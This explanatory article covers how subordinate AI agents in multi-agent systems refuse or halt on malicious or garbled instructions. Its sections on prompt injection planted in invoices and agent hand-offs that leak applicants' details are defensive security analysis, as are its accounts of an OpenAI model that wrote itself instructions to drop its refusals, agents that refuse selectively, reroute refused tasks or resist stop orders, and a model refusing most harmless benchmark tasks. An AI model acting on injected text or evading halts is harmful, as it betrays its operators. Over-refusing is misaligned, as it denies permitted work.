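# Subordinate AI agents that refuse or halt on bad instructions, and the logs and reviews that check them

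## Controllers, subordinate agents and the authority behind an instruction

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as opening files, running searches, writing code, sending messages or moving money. Many systems now combine several agents. One of them, the controller (also called an "orchestrator"), takes a request from a person, splits it into parts and sends each part to another agent. An agent that gets its task this way is a subordinate agent, or subagent, and the message it gets is a delegated instruction.

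Developers use this arrangement because parts of a job can run at the same time and each agent needs only the tools for its own part. But the agent that deletes the file or sends the money has never dealt with the person who wanted it done. It therefore needs a way to refuse or stop when an instruction is malicious or broken, and others need a way to catch an operation that nobody intended.

### What a subordinate agent sees

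A controller reads the request, drafts a plan and writes a short message for each part of it. The subordinate agent starts with that message, the standing instructions its developer wrote, and whatever tools it has. It returns a result, which the controller reads before deciding on the next step. OpenAI's developer reference lists the fields in the record of such a hand-over, including an identifier for the agent that asked for help, the model it requested, and the task itself, which may be in plain text or encrypted.

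The subordinate agent usually does not see the user's request or the other agents' work. Some developers copy the whole conversation to every agent, but long histories cost money to process and can distract a model from its part of the job, so subordinates commonly receive a brief message instead.

A company might do its bookkeeping with four agents. A controller accepts requests from the finance office. An invoice reader extracts the supplier, the sum and the account number from emailed bills. A payment agent can send money from the company's bank account, and a reviewer compares payments with bills. Someone in the finance office asks the controller to settle the week's invoices. A few minutes later, the payment agent receives an instruction to send $50,000 to an account the company has never paid. The instruction includes an invoice number and a note that the bill is due today.

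The payment agent can confirm from the information it has that the account number has the right number of digits, that the balance covers the sum, and that the account is new. It does not have the bill, the email the bill came in, the invoice reader's report or the finance office's request.

### Four origins of one message

Suppose the payment is a mistake or a crime. It could have come about in at least four ways.

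The person in charge may be malicious. For example, a finance manager authorized to use the system could open an account through an accomplice and ask the controller to pay it. Every agent would work correctly and do what its legitimate user asked. Most of the evidence would be outside the system, in who owns the account and what the manager's colleagues know about the supposed supplier.

An outsider may also have hijacked the controller, usually through prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. Language models receive both instructions and reading material as text, and nothing in the text reliably distinguishes the two. In the bookkeeping system, a bill from a stranger might contain a sentence meant for the software rather than the accounts department. The invoice reader copies the sentence into its report, and the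 controller acts on it and from then on passes on the attacker's aims. Anyone who opened the original bill could find the sentence, but the payment agent never receives the bill. How often this works in practice is a question for the experiments.

An honest controller can also make mistakes. For example, it might mistake a supplier's $50,000 quotation for an invoice and then give an instruction that is clear and complete but wrong. To discover the error, someone has to compare the quotation with the controller's transcript, which records its messages and tool calls in order.

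Finally, something may garble the message on the way. The controller wrote "500.00" for a new supplier's first small bill, but conversion software dropped the decimal point and the payment agent received 50000. This is a malformed instruction, one that is incomplete, contradictory, garbled or outside what the receiver's developer set it up to do, with no ill intent behind it. Some malformed instructions are easy to spot, such as one with a missing account number. This one looks normal, and only comparing the message sent with the one received would expose the error.

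The payment agent may receive the same words in all four cases. It may also receive them when nothing is wrong, because companies take on new suppliers and some suppliers send large bills. An agent that halts on every such message will delay many legitimate payments, and each of those halts is also an error, called a false refusal.

More context would help with some of this, though it carries a risk. If the payment agent could open the bill, it could notice that the document is a quotation, but it would also read any text an attacker had planted there.

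These origins are harder to separate than the example suggests. Outlook India's *You Are Freed* (2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that wrote summaries of its own work so that it could continue a long task with a fresh memory. OpenAI's researchers found instructions unrelated to the task in 27 of these summaries. In one, the model wrote that its future self was free of the roles that bind other chatbots and should not refuse requests unless it chose to. The model had produced these words itself, without an attacker or a software fault. OpenAI classed the behaviour as misalignment, meaning that the model departed from the objectives its developers had set, and stressed that it was extremely rare. The model was passing work to its later self, not from a controller to a subagent. Still, this is a real case of a working message that gained orders nobody had given, and "honest error"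 seems too lenient a description of it.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists encountered the underlying problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept a file of usage statistics in its home directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were there too. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

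A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate powers leads it into using them on their behalf. In Hardy's example, the program was a compiler that had permission to access a file the customer running it had no right to touch. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had one permission from the customer and another from the engineers who installed it, and it could not state which one it was using for which file.

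People now propose repairs for agents similar to the ones Hardy considered. The compiler could check file names against a list of forbidden ones, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Each exception Tymshare added to its access rules made some secure program insecure, and each restriction broke some program that had a legitimate need for access. When Hardy last wrote the rules down, they contained fourteen logical "ands" and "ors". The engineers then added a command that let a program choose the authority it was acting under. This would have protected the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

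Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both names a resource and carries permission to use it. Under that design, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing records has no capability for them to give, and the compiler never has to work out whose authority it is using.

The payment agent is in the same position as the compiler. The company gives it access to the bank, and it uses that access on the controller's instructions. A capability design would require the controller to send a permission with each task, valid for one supplier and one sum and issued by someone entitled to issue it. Text planted in a bill could then still alter the controller's instructions, but it could not produce the permission. The design protects much less against the finance manager, who can have the permission issued, and it depends on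 the controller being unable to issue permissions for itself.

Government agencies have since applied Hardy's term to AI agents. TechInformed reports that joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of five countries, including the United States and Britain, describes an actor with few privileges who manipulates a trusted agent into doing what the actor could not do directly. The agencies add a problem absent from Hardy's story, which is that the action runs under the trusted agent's identity, so the audit log people keep to reconstruct events may look legitimate and delay discovery.

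### What developers say about authority between agents

An agent that cannot tell from an instruction's wording whether to follow it might be able to decide based on the sender's authority. Two large developers have published documents on how their models should rank the parties who instruct them.

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour it intends for them. The document says the model should give weight to instructions from three kinds of "principal": Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the users who talk to it. Operators and users are defined by their role in the conversation, not by what sort of entity they are, so a machine can be either. When one Claude instance directs others, it acts as the operator, the user, or both for each of its subagents. What the subagents send back has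 the same standing as search results or shared documents, and the controller should treat any instruction in it as information rather than as a command.

Anthropic compares an operator to a manager whom an employee trusts "relatively (but not unconditionally)". It uses the same phrase for users, but compares them to adult members of the public and by default gives them slightly less latitude. Claude should generally follow an operator's instruction without asking why if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, and should give less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm grows.

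Paying a new supplier is ordinary for a business, so the instruction to send $50,000 is plausible in all four of the bad histories. The remaining consideration is the sliding scale of harm. A large transfer is hard to reverse, and Anthropic wants Claude to decline actions that could do severe or irreversible harm, even on request. Whether a $50,000 loss is severe depends on the company, another fact the payment agent may not have.

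When an invoice reader reports a sentence planted in a bill, the controller should treat it as information. If the controller mistakenly writes the sentence into a task, the payment agent receives the same demand with an operator's authority. Agents below the controller depend on it to keep reported information separate from instructions, and they cannot tell from a message alone whether it has done so.

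Claude owes courtesy but not obedience to agents outside the hierarchy, such as the supplier's own AI agent writing to demand payment, and may treat them with suspicion once they act with ill intent. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of unverified claims of higher authority, except when they ask for more caution. The payment agent can therefore follow an unverified message, apparently from the operator, that tells it not to pay, but not one that lifts a spending limit.

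In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic says that roles in systems with many agents can be ambiguous, and asks Claude to use discernment when they are. The company expected to provide more detailed guidance on such settings later. It also acknowledges that the models' behaviour may fall short of the document.

OpenAI's corresponding document is the Model Spec. Its core, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, is a "chain of command" that gives every instruction a level of authority and determines which one prevails in a conflict. OpenAI names itself, developers and users as the sources of instructions. Instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs count as information, under a rule from the first version, in 2024, that the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The two companies agree closely on how to treat such planted text.

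OpenAI issued the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, ties the revision to models that take more consequential actions and so need to understand intentions as well as specific instructions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises the order of authority: OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer within both. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compares the old and new texts and finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, but points out a new note that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act or acting indirectly.

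That note binds the agent that assigns the work. A controller under orders not to pay new accounts may not have the payment agent do it instead. Anthropic's sentence about orchestrators covers how the agent receiving the work should rank the sender. A system needs both rules because a hijacked controller has stopped following the first.

The new Model Spec also revises its list of the sources of risk, which according to thezvi now consists of manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. These correspond rather well to the hijacked controller, the controller that errs, and the malicious person in charge, but a message garbled by ordinary software has no obvious place among them. thezvi objects that the new list merges misaligned goals with errors of execution, which the earlier list separated. The merger may matter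 little to a subordinate agent, which cannot see the difference anyway, but it matters a great deal to whoever investigates afterwards.

One of the Spec's examples is close to the bookkeeping case. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) describes a model with standing permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000. The bank details can still require the model to stop, even when the sum is within that limit. In another example, the model arranges a business trip with a $4,000 cap and a twenty-four-hour limit, and it must stay within both even when exceeding them would serve the user. Both examples concern scope, the actions and resources that an assigned task permits. They describe what OpenAI is aiming for, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports the company's caveat that its current models do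 not yet fully reflect the new text.

### Refusing, halting and outside checks

Rules about rank determine whom an agent believes by default. They do not protect anyone when the trusted party is at fault, so a system also needs other protections, three of which are worth distinguishing.

An agent refuses when it judges an instruction to be wrong and declines to carry it out. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse as a "transparent conscientious objector", which means Claude may keep its reasons to itself but must make clear that it is not helping. This openness matters more in a chain of agents than in a conversation, because a subagent that silently does half its task leads the controller to report the whole task as finished. However, an agent can refuse only if it recognises that an instruction is wrong, and the payment agent sees little information that would show this.

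Halting safely requires less of the agent, which need only notice that it cannot tell whether to proceed, or that the instruction is outside its scope, and then enter a safe fail-state, a condition chosen so that stopping does little harm. For the payment agent, this might mean leaving the money where it is, marking the bill as open and asking someone. The new account is reason enough to ask, whichever of the four histories explains it. Halting can lead to late fees and delayed deliveries, and Anthropic says that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe, so the rules for when to halt need some care. The choice of whom to ask needs care too. If the message was garbled, the controller will probably see that it never wrote $50,000. But the dishonest finance manager will confirm the order, and a hijacked controller may do the same.

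Checks by others can work even when the agent has noticed nothing wrong. In peer review, another agent examines an instruction, plan or action. In an independent audit, the auditor neither gave the instruction nor carried it out, and does not depend on those who did for access. Anthropic tells Claude that it need not act as the last line of defence, since the company and its operators can have their own safeguards. OpenAI runs the long-running agents it uses internally in an isolated environment, gives agents separate identities, uses automatic review and monitors the agents' activity.

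How much such a check adds depends on where the checker gets its facts. The reviewer in the bookkeeping system will catch the dropped decimal point if it opens the original bill. If it works from the payment agent's copy of the instruction, it will miss the error because the copy contains it too. A forged bill from the finance manager's accomplice would pass either way. Catching it requires someone who can look up who owns the account and whom the manager cannot shut out.

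## How a subordinate agent can refuse or halt safely

The payment agent has to decide how to handle an instruction it cannot fully check. Operating systems have had the same problem for decades, since they also handle requests without information about what users want. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for protecting data on shared machines. Three of them are closely relevant to how an agent should refuse or stop.

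The first, fail-safe defaults, means that a system denies access unless some rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes a designer's mistakes easier to detect. If a rule wrongly withholds permission, somebody with a legitimate need is blocked and complains, so the mistake soon comes to light, whereas a rule that fails to keep somebody out may go unnoticed. The payment agent should therefore work from a list of suppliers it may pay. A list of accounts it may not pay would have the same weakness as a list of forbidden files for Tymshare's compiler.

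*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency. The door must open from the inside because, in a fire, a locked door is more dangerous than an unlocked one. The safe state for an agent that stops likewise depends on what could go wrong.

Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object against current authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. An agent that confirmed a supplier on Monday should check again before paying on Friday. Least privilege means giving each program only the powers its job requires. This limits the damage from an error and the number of programs to examine afterwards. The payment agent, for example,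 does not need permission to edit suppliers' bank details.

The argument for fail-safe defaults depends on somebody complaining about refusals. A controller that meets a refusal may look for another way to finish the job instead of complaining. The argument therefore applies to agents only if a person hears about the refusals.

### Five checks on a delegated instruction

An agent, or the software around it, can check each instruction against five questions. Ordinary code can handle most of the first four, but the fifth depends heavily on a model's judgment.

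Code can check whether an instruction is well formed by testing whether every required field is present, whether the account number has a valid length and whether two fields contradict each other. It gives the same answer every time, and text planted in a bill cannot manipulate it. However, if the conversion software turns $500.00 into $50,000, the code will pass the wrong amount unless the controller also sends a checksum that it computed before the conversion.

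A subordinate agent can check who issued an instruction by its digital signature, which confirms that the message came from the holder of a particular secret key. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a person sign a "delegation token", a small file that identifies the person and the agent and states the limits of the task, when the permission expires and how to revoke it. A bank or another agent could verify all of this before acting. But a hijacked controller still has its key, so it can sign bad instructions. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, recommends that data also carry a record of its sources that the system adds to at each hand-over. Software outside the language model can then block a chain of commands that the designer never allowed, such as one that leads from an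 emailed bill to a bank transfer.

A system can check whether the issuer had the authority to give an instruction by looking it up in a table. The table might allow the controller to order payments to existing suppliers but allow only the finance office to approve new suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine argues that a separate policy layer should make and record this decision, rather than developers leaving it to the model's reasoning. Even if a persuasive message changes who the model treats as being in charge, it cannot change a table the model has no permission to edit.

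*Is it within scope?* South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources from limits on tasks. Files, accounts and tools can be listed, and code can enforce the list. Tasks are harder to list. A person understands "Pay only genuine invoices", but no access rule expresses it, and a model may interpret a phrase like "sensitive data" differently in different contexts. South and colleagues conclude that enforcement should rely on structured limits on resources, with instructions in ordinary language as additional guidance.

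*Is the likely effect harmful?* Code can check rough indicators, such as the sum, whether the account is new and whether anyone could reverse the action. Anything further requires reading the instruction and considering whether it makes sense. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal that reports no experiments, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that for current models the zone covers nearly everything that does not trigger a safety filter, so every agent in a long chain can pass on a subtle error. They want agents to question requests that the rules permit but the context makes doubtful. They also concede that malicious intent is hard to detect in an isolated sub-task, because an adversary can divide a harmful plan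 into harmless-looking parts.

The subordinate agent is therefore weakest at the last check. A sensible arrangement runs the code first and lets the model add refusals but never overturn the code's, so the lists and limits still apply if somebody deceives the model.

### What to do instead of proceeding

An agent that fails to clear an instruction has several options, and each can go wrong in its own way.

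| Outcome | What the payment agent does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse with a reason | Declines, and reports that the account is not on the supplier list | A detailed reason shows an attacker what to change |
| Ask | Queries the amount with the controller or the finance office | The bad instruction may have come from whoever answers |
| Pause for a person | Holds the payment until an authorised employee decides | The employee is away, or approves without reading |
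| Undo | Asks the bank to recall money already sent | The recipient may have moved it |
| Continue with reduced powers | Pays the known suppliers and leaves the new account | A later step may assume that every bill is paid |

South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who face frequent requests for permission grant them without proper review. Tomašev and colleagues would let routine tasks run without interruption and require a written justification only when the stakes or uncertainty rise. When an agent refuses, it can send the full reason to a person and only a short code to the controller.

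Stopping can also do harm. Suppose the bank accepts a payment and the agent halts before marking the bill as paid. The next agent finds the bill still open and pays it again. Similarly, an agent transferring money between two of the company's own accounts might debit one and stop before crediting the other. Databases avoid this with transactions, which make either all of a group of changes or none of them, but an agent works across a bank, an email system and accounting software that have no shared transaction mechanism.

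The usual remedy is a safe checkpoint, a point in the task when the records agree with one another and someone else could take over. The payment agent has one just before it contacts the bank and another after it updates the bill. It should make its checks at the first and then normally continue to the second. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a standard format for partial work, which agents would save regularly to shared storage so that a replacement agent could resume without starting over. A person called in after a halt needs the same information.

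If the doubt arises after the agent has acted, it may need to take a compensating action, which offsets the first, such as a reversing entry or a correction sent after a mistaken email. This seldom restores things exactly. The designer also has to authorize these actions in advance, which is in tension with least privilege, and apply the same checks to them, since an attacker could try to trigger a false refund.

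Tomašev and colleagues make the response to a failed sub-task depend on whether the sub-task can be reversed. If it is reversible, the system may hand it to another agent automatically. If it is irreversible and important, the system must terminate it at once or call a person. Immediate termination works well before the bank has the payment order. In the seconds afterwards, it produces the half-finished state just described, so the rule should let the agent continue to the nearest checkpoint in that case.

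Every pause also needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when the limit passes. If nobody answers a question about a payment in time, the agent should never treat the silence as approval, and should ask a second person. Other jobs need different defaults, because an agent that controls a cooling system, for example, cannot wait indefinitely with the pumps off.

Permissions can also run out partway through a task. Saltzer and Schroeder describe this problem in the case of an owner who revokes access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file is sensitive, but cutting them off immediately may cause serious disruption. Permission to make a payment should last at least until the record-keeping that follows the payment is done.

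### Retries and rerouting

Software commonly retries after a failure, which makes sense when a network connection drops, but retrying a refused instruction makes it more likely that an agent will eventually carry it out. If an agent refuses a certain bad instruction nine times out of ten and a controller rewords it ten times, the chance that the agent accepts at least one version is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. That figure assumes independent attempts, and real attempts by one model will resemble one another, but the risk still rises with each new wording. Sending the task to other agents has a similar effect. If the controller can keep trying agents until one complies, having nine careful agents out of ten adds little protection.

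The system therefore has to record why an agent did not act. After a timeout, it can retry a limited number of times, provided the bank can recognise a repeated payment by its reference number and ignore it. If the agent lacked a needed skill, the system can assign the task to a different agent. If the agent doubted that the instruction was legitimate, the system should attach the refusal to the task, where every agent can see it. The task should then be reopened only in response to new information or by a person with the right authority.

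*Intelligent AI Delegation* does not draw this line clearly. Tomašev and colleagues do worry about tasks bouncing between barely qualified agents, and they propose waiting periods and rising fees for frequent reassignment. These measures slow the search for a willing agent but don't end it. Their framework also includes a market in which agents bid for work, where a task will tend to go to whichever agent objects least unless refusals are passed on with it. Infosecurity Magazine says that for single agents, too, a blocked request should not quietly become an instruction to find another route. It also recommends a tested procedure for cancelling queued actions and revoking credentials, because queued payments could otherwise go out after the agent has stopped.

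### When the risk justifies a halt

The agent, or more realistically its designer, has to decide how much suspicion is enough. Let p be the probability that an instruction is bad, L the loss if the agent carries out a bad one, and C the cost of a false refusal. Proceeding has an expected cost of pL. Halting costs C only when the instruction was good, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Halting is cheaper when

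pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + L).

If a false refusal costs $20 of an employee's time and a bad payment loses $50,000, the agent should halt when the chance that an instruction is bad exceeds 20/50,020, or about 0.04% (one in 2,500).

That calculation assumes halting costs nothing when the instruction really was bad. Suppose instead that stopping always costs a further H, because it leaves the books in a mess or misses a deadline with a penalty attached. The expected cost of halting is then (1 − p)C + H, and the threshold becomes (C + H)/(C + L). If H is $5,000, the threshold rises to 5,020/50,020, or about 10%. This difference is the reason for checkpoints. An agent that raises its doubts before it contacts the bank can justify halting at a 0.04% chance that the instruction is bad, while one that raises them halfway through needs a chance about 250 times higher.

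The agent can weigh asking someone in the same way. If a question costs A and the person who answers catches a share d of bad instructions, asking is better than proceeding when pdL is greater than A. If the agent asks the dishonest finance manager, d is zero, so asking is not worthwhile however suspicious the agent is.

No agent can tell from a single message whether the odds that it is bad are one in 2,500 or one in 250. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. The numbers are more useful for whole classes of action, because a company can look up what share of past payments to new accounts was bad and, if it exceeds the threshold, hold all such payments for approval. The rule assumes that a company cares only about average losses. A company that could not survive losing $50,000 should set a lower threshold. Attackers will also learn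 which classes go through unchecked and target those.

An agent with a low threshold for refusing each step can interrupt most long tasks unnecessarily. If it wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate steps and the errors are independent, it will stop at least once without good reason in about 64% of 50-step tasks (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Keeping that figure below 5% would require a false-refusal rate of about 0.1% per step. False refusals that cluster in a few unusual tasks would interrupt fewer tasks, so 64% is only a rough guide.

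The halting rule itself can reduce the number of wrong stops. Most of the 50 steps involve reading files or drafting text, where L is small. If a bad step would cost only $20 to fix, the threshold is 50%, and the agent should continue even with considerable doubt. If just three steps move money, and only those get the strict check with its 2% error rate, about 6% of tasks stop wrongly.

### Permissions that can only shrink

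Halting rules matter less if a bad instruction can have little effect. Hardy's capabilities attach a permission to each request, and researchers have extended the idea to chains of agents. *AI Identity* (2026) calls the principle "scope attenuation", which means that each delegation may narrow the set of permitted actions but never widen it.

In the bookkeeping system, the finance office might permit the controller to pay this week's invoices from listed suppliers, up to $10,000 each. The controller narrows this permission to one supplier, one invoice and $500.00, then passes it to the payment agent. If the message then arrives asking for $50,000, the payment fails because it doesn't match the permission, and nobody has to judge the request. A hijacked controller can't add the attacker's account either, because it can only pass on permissions it has, and it has none to pay new accounts.

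Tomašev and colleagues describe building this with what they call Delegation Capability Tokens. Their example is read-only access to one project's folder in a company's online file store. The idea comes from macaroons, which are access credentials that any holder can add restrictions to. Each new restriction produces a new cryptographic seal computed from the previous one, and the holder passes on only the newest seal. The next agent can add restrictions but cannot remove any, because it cannot work back to an earlier seal.

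Existing systems make it awkward to narrow permissions as one agent delegates to another. OAuth, the standard through which one online service lets another into a user's account, allows only the issuing server to narrow a permission, according to *AIP* (2026). When an intermediary exchanges an OAuth permission for a new one, the new one contains no record of the delegation chain behind it. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a related login standard, would require services to validate the whole chain and ensure that permissions narrow at each step. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) instead adds delegation rules on top of a company's existing access policies, so the company would not have to rewrite them. *AI Identity* reports that no token format with a verifiable chain is yet in wide use.

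Someone also has to write the limits. South and colleagues propose that a person state them in ordinary language, a model translate them into formal rules, and the person approve the result. They apply the same method between agents. A project-management agent passes a request and its limits to an accounting agent, which replies with a precise version, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The first agent or the user then confirms it. They acknowledge that people may miss errors in the translation and that planted text could lead a model to write rules that are too permissive. If an attacker controls the first agent, its confirmation adds no protection, so it is safer to ask the user.

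An agent with shrinking permissions can still do damage within their limits. The bank would approve each of twenty unnecessary $9,000 payments to a listed supplier, unless it also kept a running total. It would also approve a payment if the controller mistook a listed supplier's quotation for an invoice. Shrinking permissions cap L in the halting rule but have little effect on p.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

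CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the design that security researchers discuss most often as a defence against prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL's two language models work with a separate program, the interpreter. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program before anything opens the emails or web pages involved. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts specific facts, such as a client's name. The interpreter executes the plan and labels each fact with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against the company's policy.

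With CaMeL, a sentence planted in a bill cannot add a payment to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never read the bill. It might still corrupt a fact, for example by getting the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number as the supplier's. Using the labels, the interpreter can enforce a policy that account numbers must come from the company's own supplier list, and reject one that came from an email.

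*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks and attacks, with comparable task performance. But CaMeL uses more tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge for models. On the same benchmark, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with an undefended agent. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) recorded a rise in output from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000 over 17 tasks, a small sample.

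The trade-off is clearer with small models. In tests by *CapLite* (2026), CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks and used 93,700 tokens per episode, compared with 28,000 with no defence. CapLite, the paper's own design, used fewer tokens than CaMeL and let no attacks through. Both completed about 29% of tasks under attack. Three rival defences completed between 35% and 41%, but let through between 214 and 676 attacks.

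All these tests concern a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that running CaMeL on every agent in a group does not make the group safe. A controller can treat a document as untrusted throughout and still paste a summary of it into its message to the next agent. That agent treats the message as its user's instruction and gives it to its privileged model. In their demonstration, this led the receiving agent to send job applicants' details to an outsider. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, CaMeL's guarantee fails in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, because some legitimate request will always lead one agent to build another's instruction from such data.

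Their fix gives each hand-over two channels. One holds the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other holds the data as sealed values that the receiving agent's program can use but its privileged model cannot read. The payment agent would receive "pay the attached sum to the attached account", with a label on each value showing its source.

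Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with five models and 949 attack cases for each model and setting. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately and 0.0% with the two channels. GPT-4.1, at 36.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 24.6%, account for nearly all of the 12.9% average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, although the researchers caution that stronger attacks might have succeeded. The second channel adds only a small gain on this benchmark. The better argument for it is that every attack that got past the separate defences had crossed between agents in the way the demonstration showed.

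Using the two channels lowers task success only slightly more than CaMeL alone does. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Adding the second channel lowered it by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 for the strongest two. One of those two, Claude Fable 5, also refused 52 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks with no attack present. The researchers suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks, in which case the refusal rate would be weak evidence about ordinary use.

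CaMeL also limits what a subordinate agent can notice. A planner that never reads the bill cannot detect that it is a quotation. The designer can partly make up for this by adding a fixed check to the plan. For example, the quarantined model could classify the document as an invoice, a quotation or neither, and the plan would halt unless the answer was "invoice". Text planted in the document may influence the answer, but it can only affect whether the plan pays or halts, and the plan already includes both outcomes. CaMeL does not protect against a bad request from the finance manager, because it assumes that request can be trusted.

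CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs, so a rejected plan leaves nothing to undo. It converts the plan into a map of every route the program could take and tests each route against rules. One rule forbids taking the recipient or amount of any payment from an untrusted source. Another can require that every ticket the plan opens will eventually close, to guard against half-finished work. The checker returns the route that broke the rule, and the planning model may revise its plan a limited number of times. Repeated attempts are less dangerous than with a model as judge, because the checker always returns the same verdict on the same plan. However, it treats loops cautiously and therefore blocks some safe plans.

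### Does the freedom to refuse weaken control?

A manager might object that an agent free to refuse is harder to control, because nobody can list in advance every order it will decline. A model with faulty objectives might even refuse a correction and present the refusal as principled.

An agent that always complies will obey whoever gives the orders, so an attacker who hijacks the controller also gains control of a company's payment agent. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about agents refusing too little than too much. They compare the problem to the "authority gradient" in aviation, where junior crew members hesitate to challenge a senior one. Models trained to please and to follow instructions, they argue, may be similarly reluctant.

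An agent may decline a task, but it may not resist an order to halt, the loss of its permissions or its own replacement. A refusal then only means that the agent doesn't act, and people can look into it and still do the job themselves or assign it elsewhere. Anthropic's rule on unverified messages has a similar asymmetry in favour of caution. People should also be able to stop an agent without its agreement. For example, if the bank can cancel the payment agent's credentials, the company doesn't have to persuade the agent to stop.

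This reply works well for a single payment that has not started, but less well when stopping requires action. An agent that receives a halt order in the middle of a transfer and spends ten more seconds updating the records is behaving responsibly, but from outside it may look exactly like an agent that is ignoring the order. The designer can list a few permitted closing steps and set a time limit for them, but someone still needs the power to cut the agent off before it finishes.

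Refusing to act also amounts to refusing to stop when one agent's task is to stop another, as when the company orders it to cancel queued payments or revoke a compromised credential. Ordinary code should handle such functions, or at least an agent that has no discretion over them.

Stop orders can also be false. Saltzer and Schroeder counted unauthorised denial of use as a security violation alongside theft and tampering, and an agent that halts for anyone gives an outsider an easy way to shut down a company's payments. Checking who sent the stop order would prevent this, but the agent might then ignore a genuine order in an emergency. For most payments, a false halt does less harm than ignoring a genuine stop order, and the agent can require stronger proof of the sender's authority to restart than to stop.

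Restarting raises the question of who may overrule a refusal. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to accept "valid overrides", but a hijacked controller will present its override as valid. Another of the 1975 principles, separation of privilege, suggests requiring two separate parties to approve an override. Both the finance manager and a second employee would have to approve the $50,000, which helps unless they are working together.

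The hardest case is an agent that refuses selectively. Suppose a subordinate agent receives five proposed plans over a week and declines four, each time with a plausible reason. It has never resisted a stop order or taken a forbidden action, yet it has in effect chosen which plan goes ahead. No single refusal would reveal this, so someone would have to compare the agent's refusals over many tasks.

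## How logs and independent reviewers can catch unintended operations

Reviewers can compare an agent's refusals over several weeks only if the system records them. Investigating the $50,000 payment also requires a record, because each agent saw only part of the job and none can explain all of it afterwards.

### What a log entry has to contain

According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), online services commonly log an agent's request as if the user had made it directly, so the logs don't show that an agent was involved. The paper's remedy is a credential that, like a delegation token, identifies both the person and the agent. When a request passes through several agents, each log entry also has to identify the one before it. In the sample format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), every entry refers to the task that called it, so an investigator can trace a bank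 transfer back to a person's request.

A log entry for a delegated action needs this chain of delegation, the instruction exactly as the agent received it, the permissions in force at the time, the decision and the reason for it, the action, and the effect that the outside system recorded. The table shows these items for the case where the controller wrote "500.00" and conversion software dropped the decimal point. In this version, the company gives its agents broad permissions, so nothing blocks the payment.

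| Field | Entry 1: controller | Entry 2: payment agent | Entry 3: bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting for | Finance clerk, request 118 | Controller, for the clerk, request 118 | Payment agent, request 118 |
| Instruction received | "Settle this week's invoices" | "Pay 50000 to account 4471, invoice 2093, due today" | Transfer $50,000 to account 4471 |
| Permissions in force | Order payments up to $100,000 | Make payments up to $100,000 | Accept orders signed with the agent's key |
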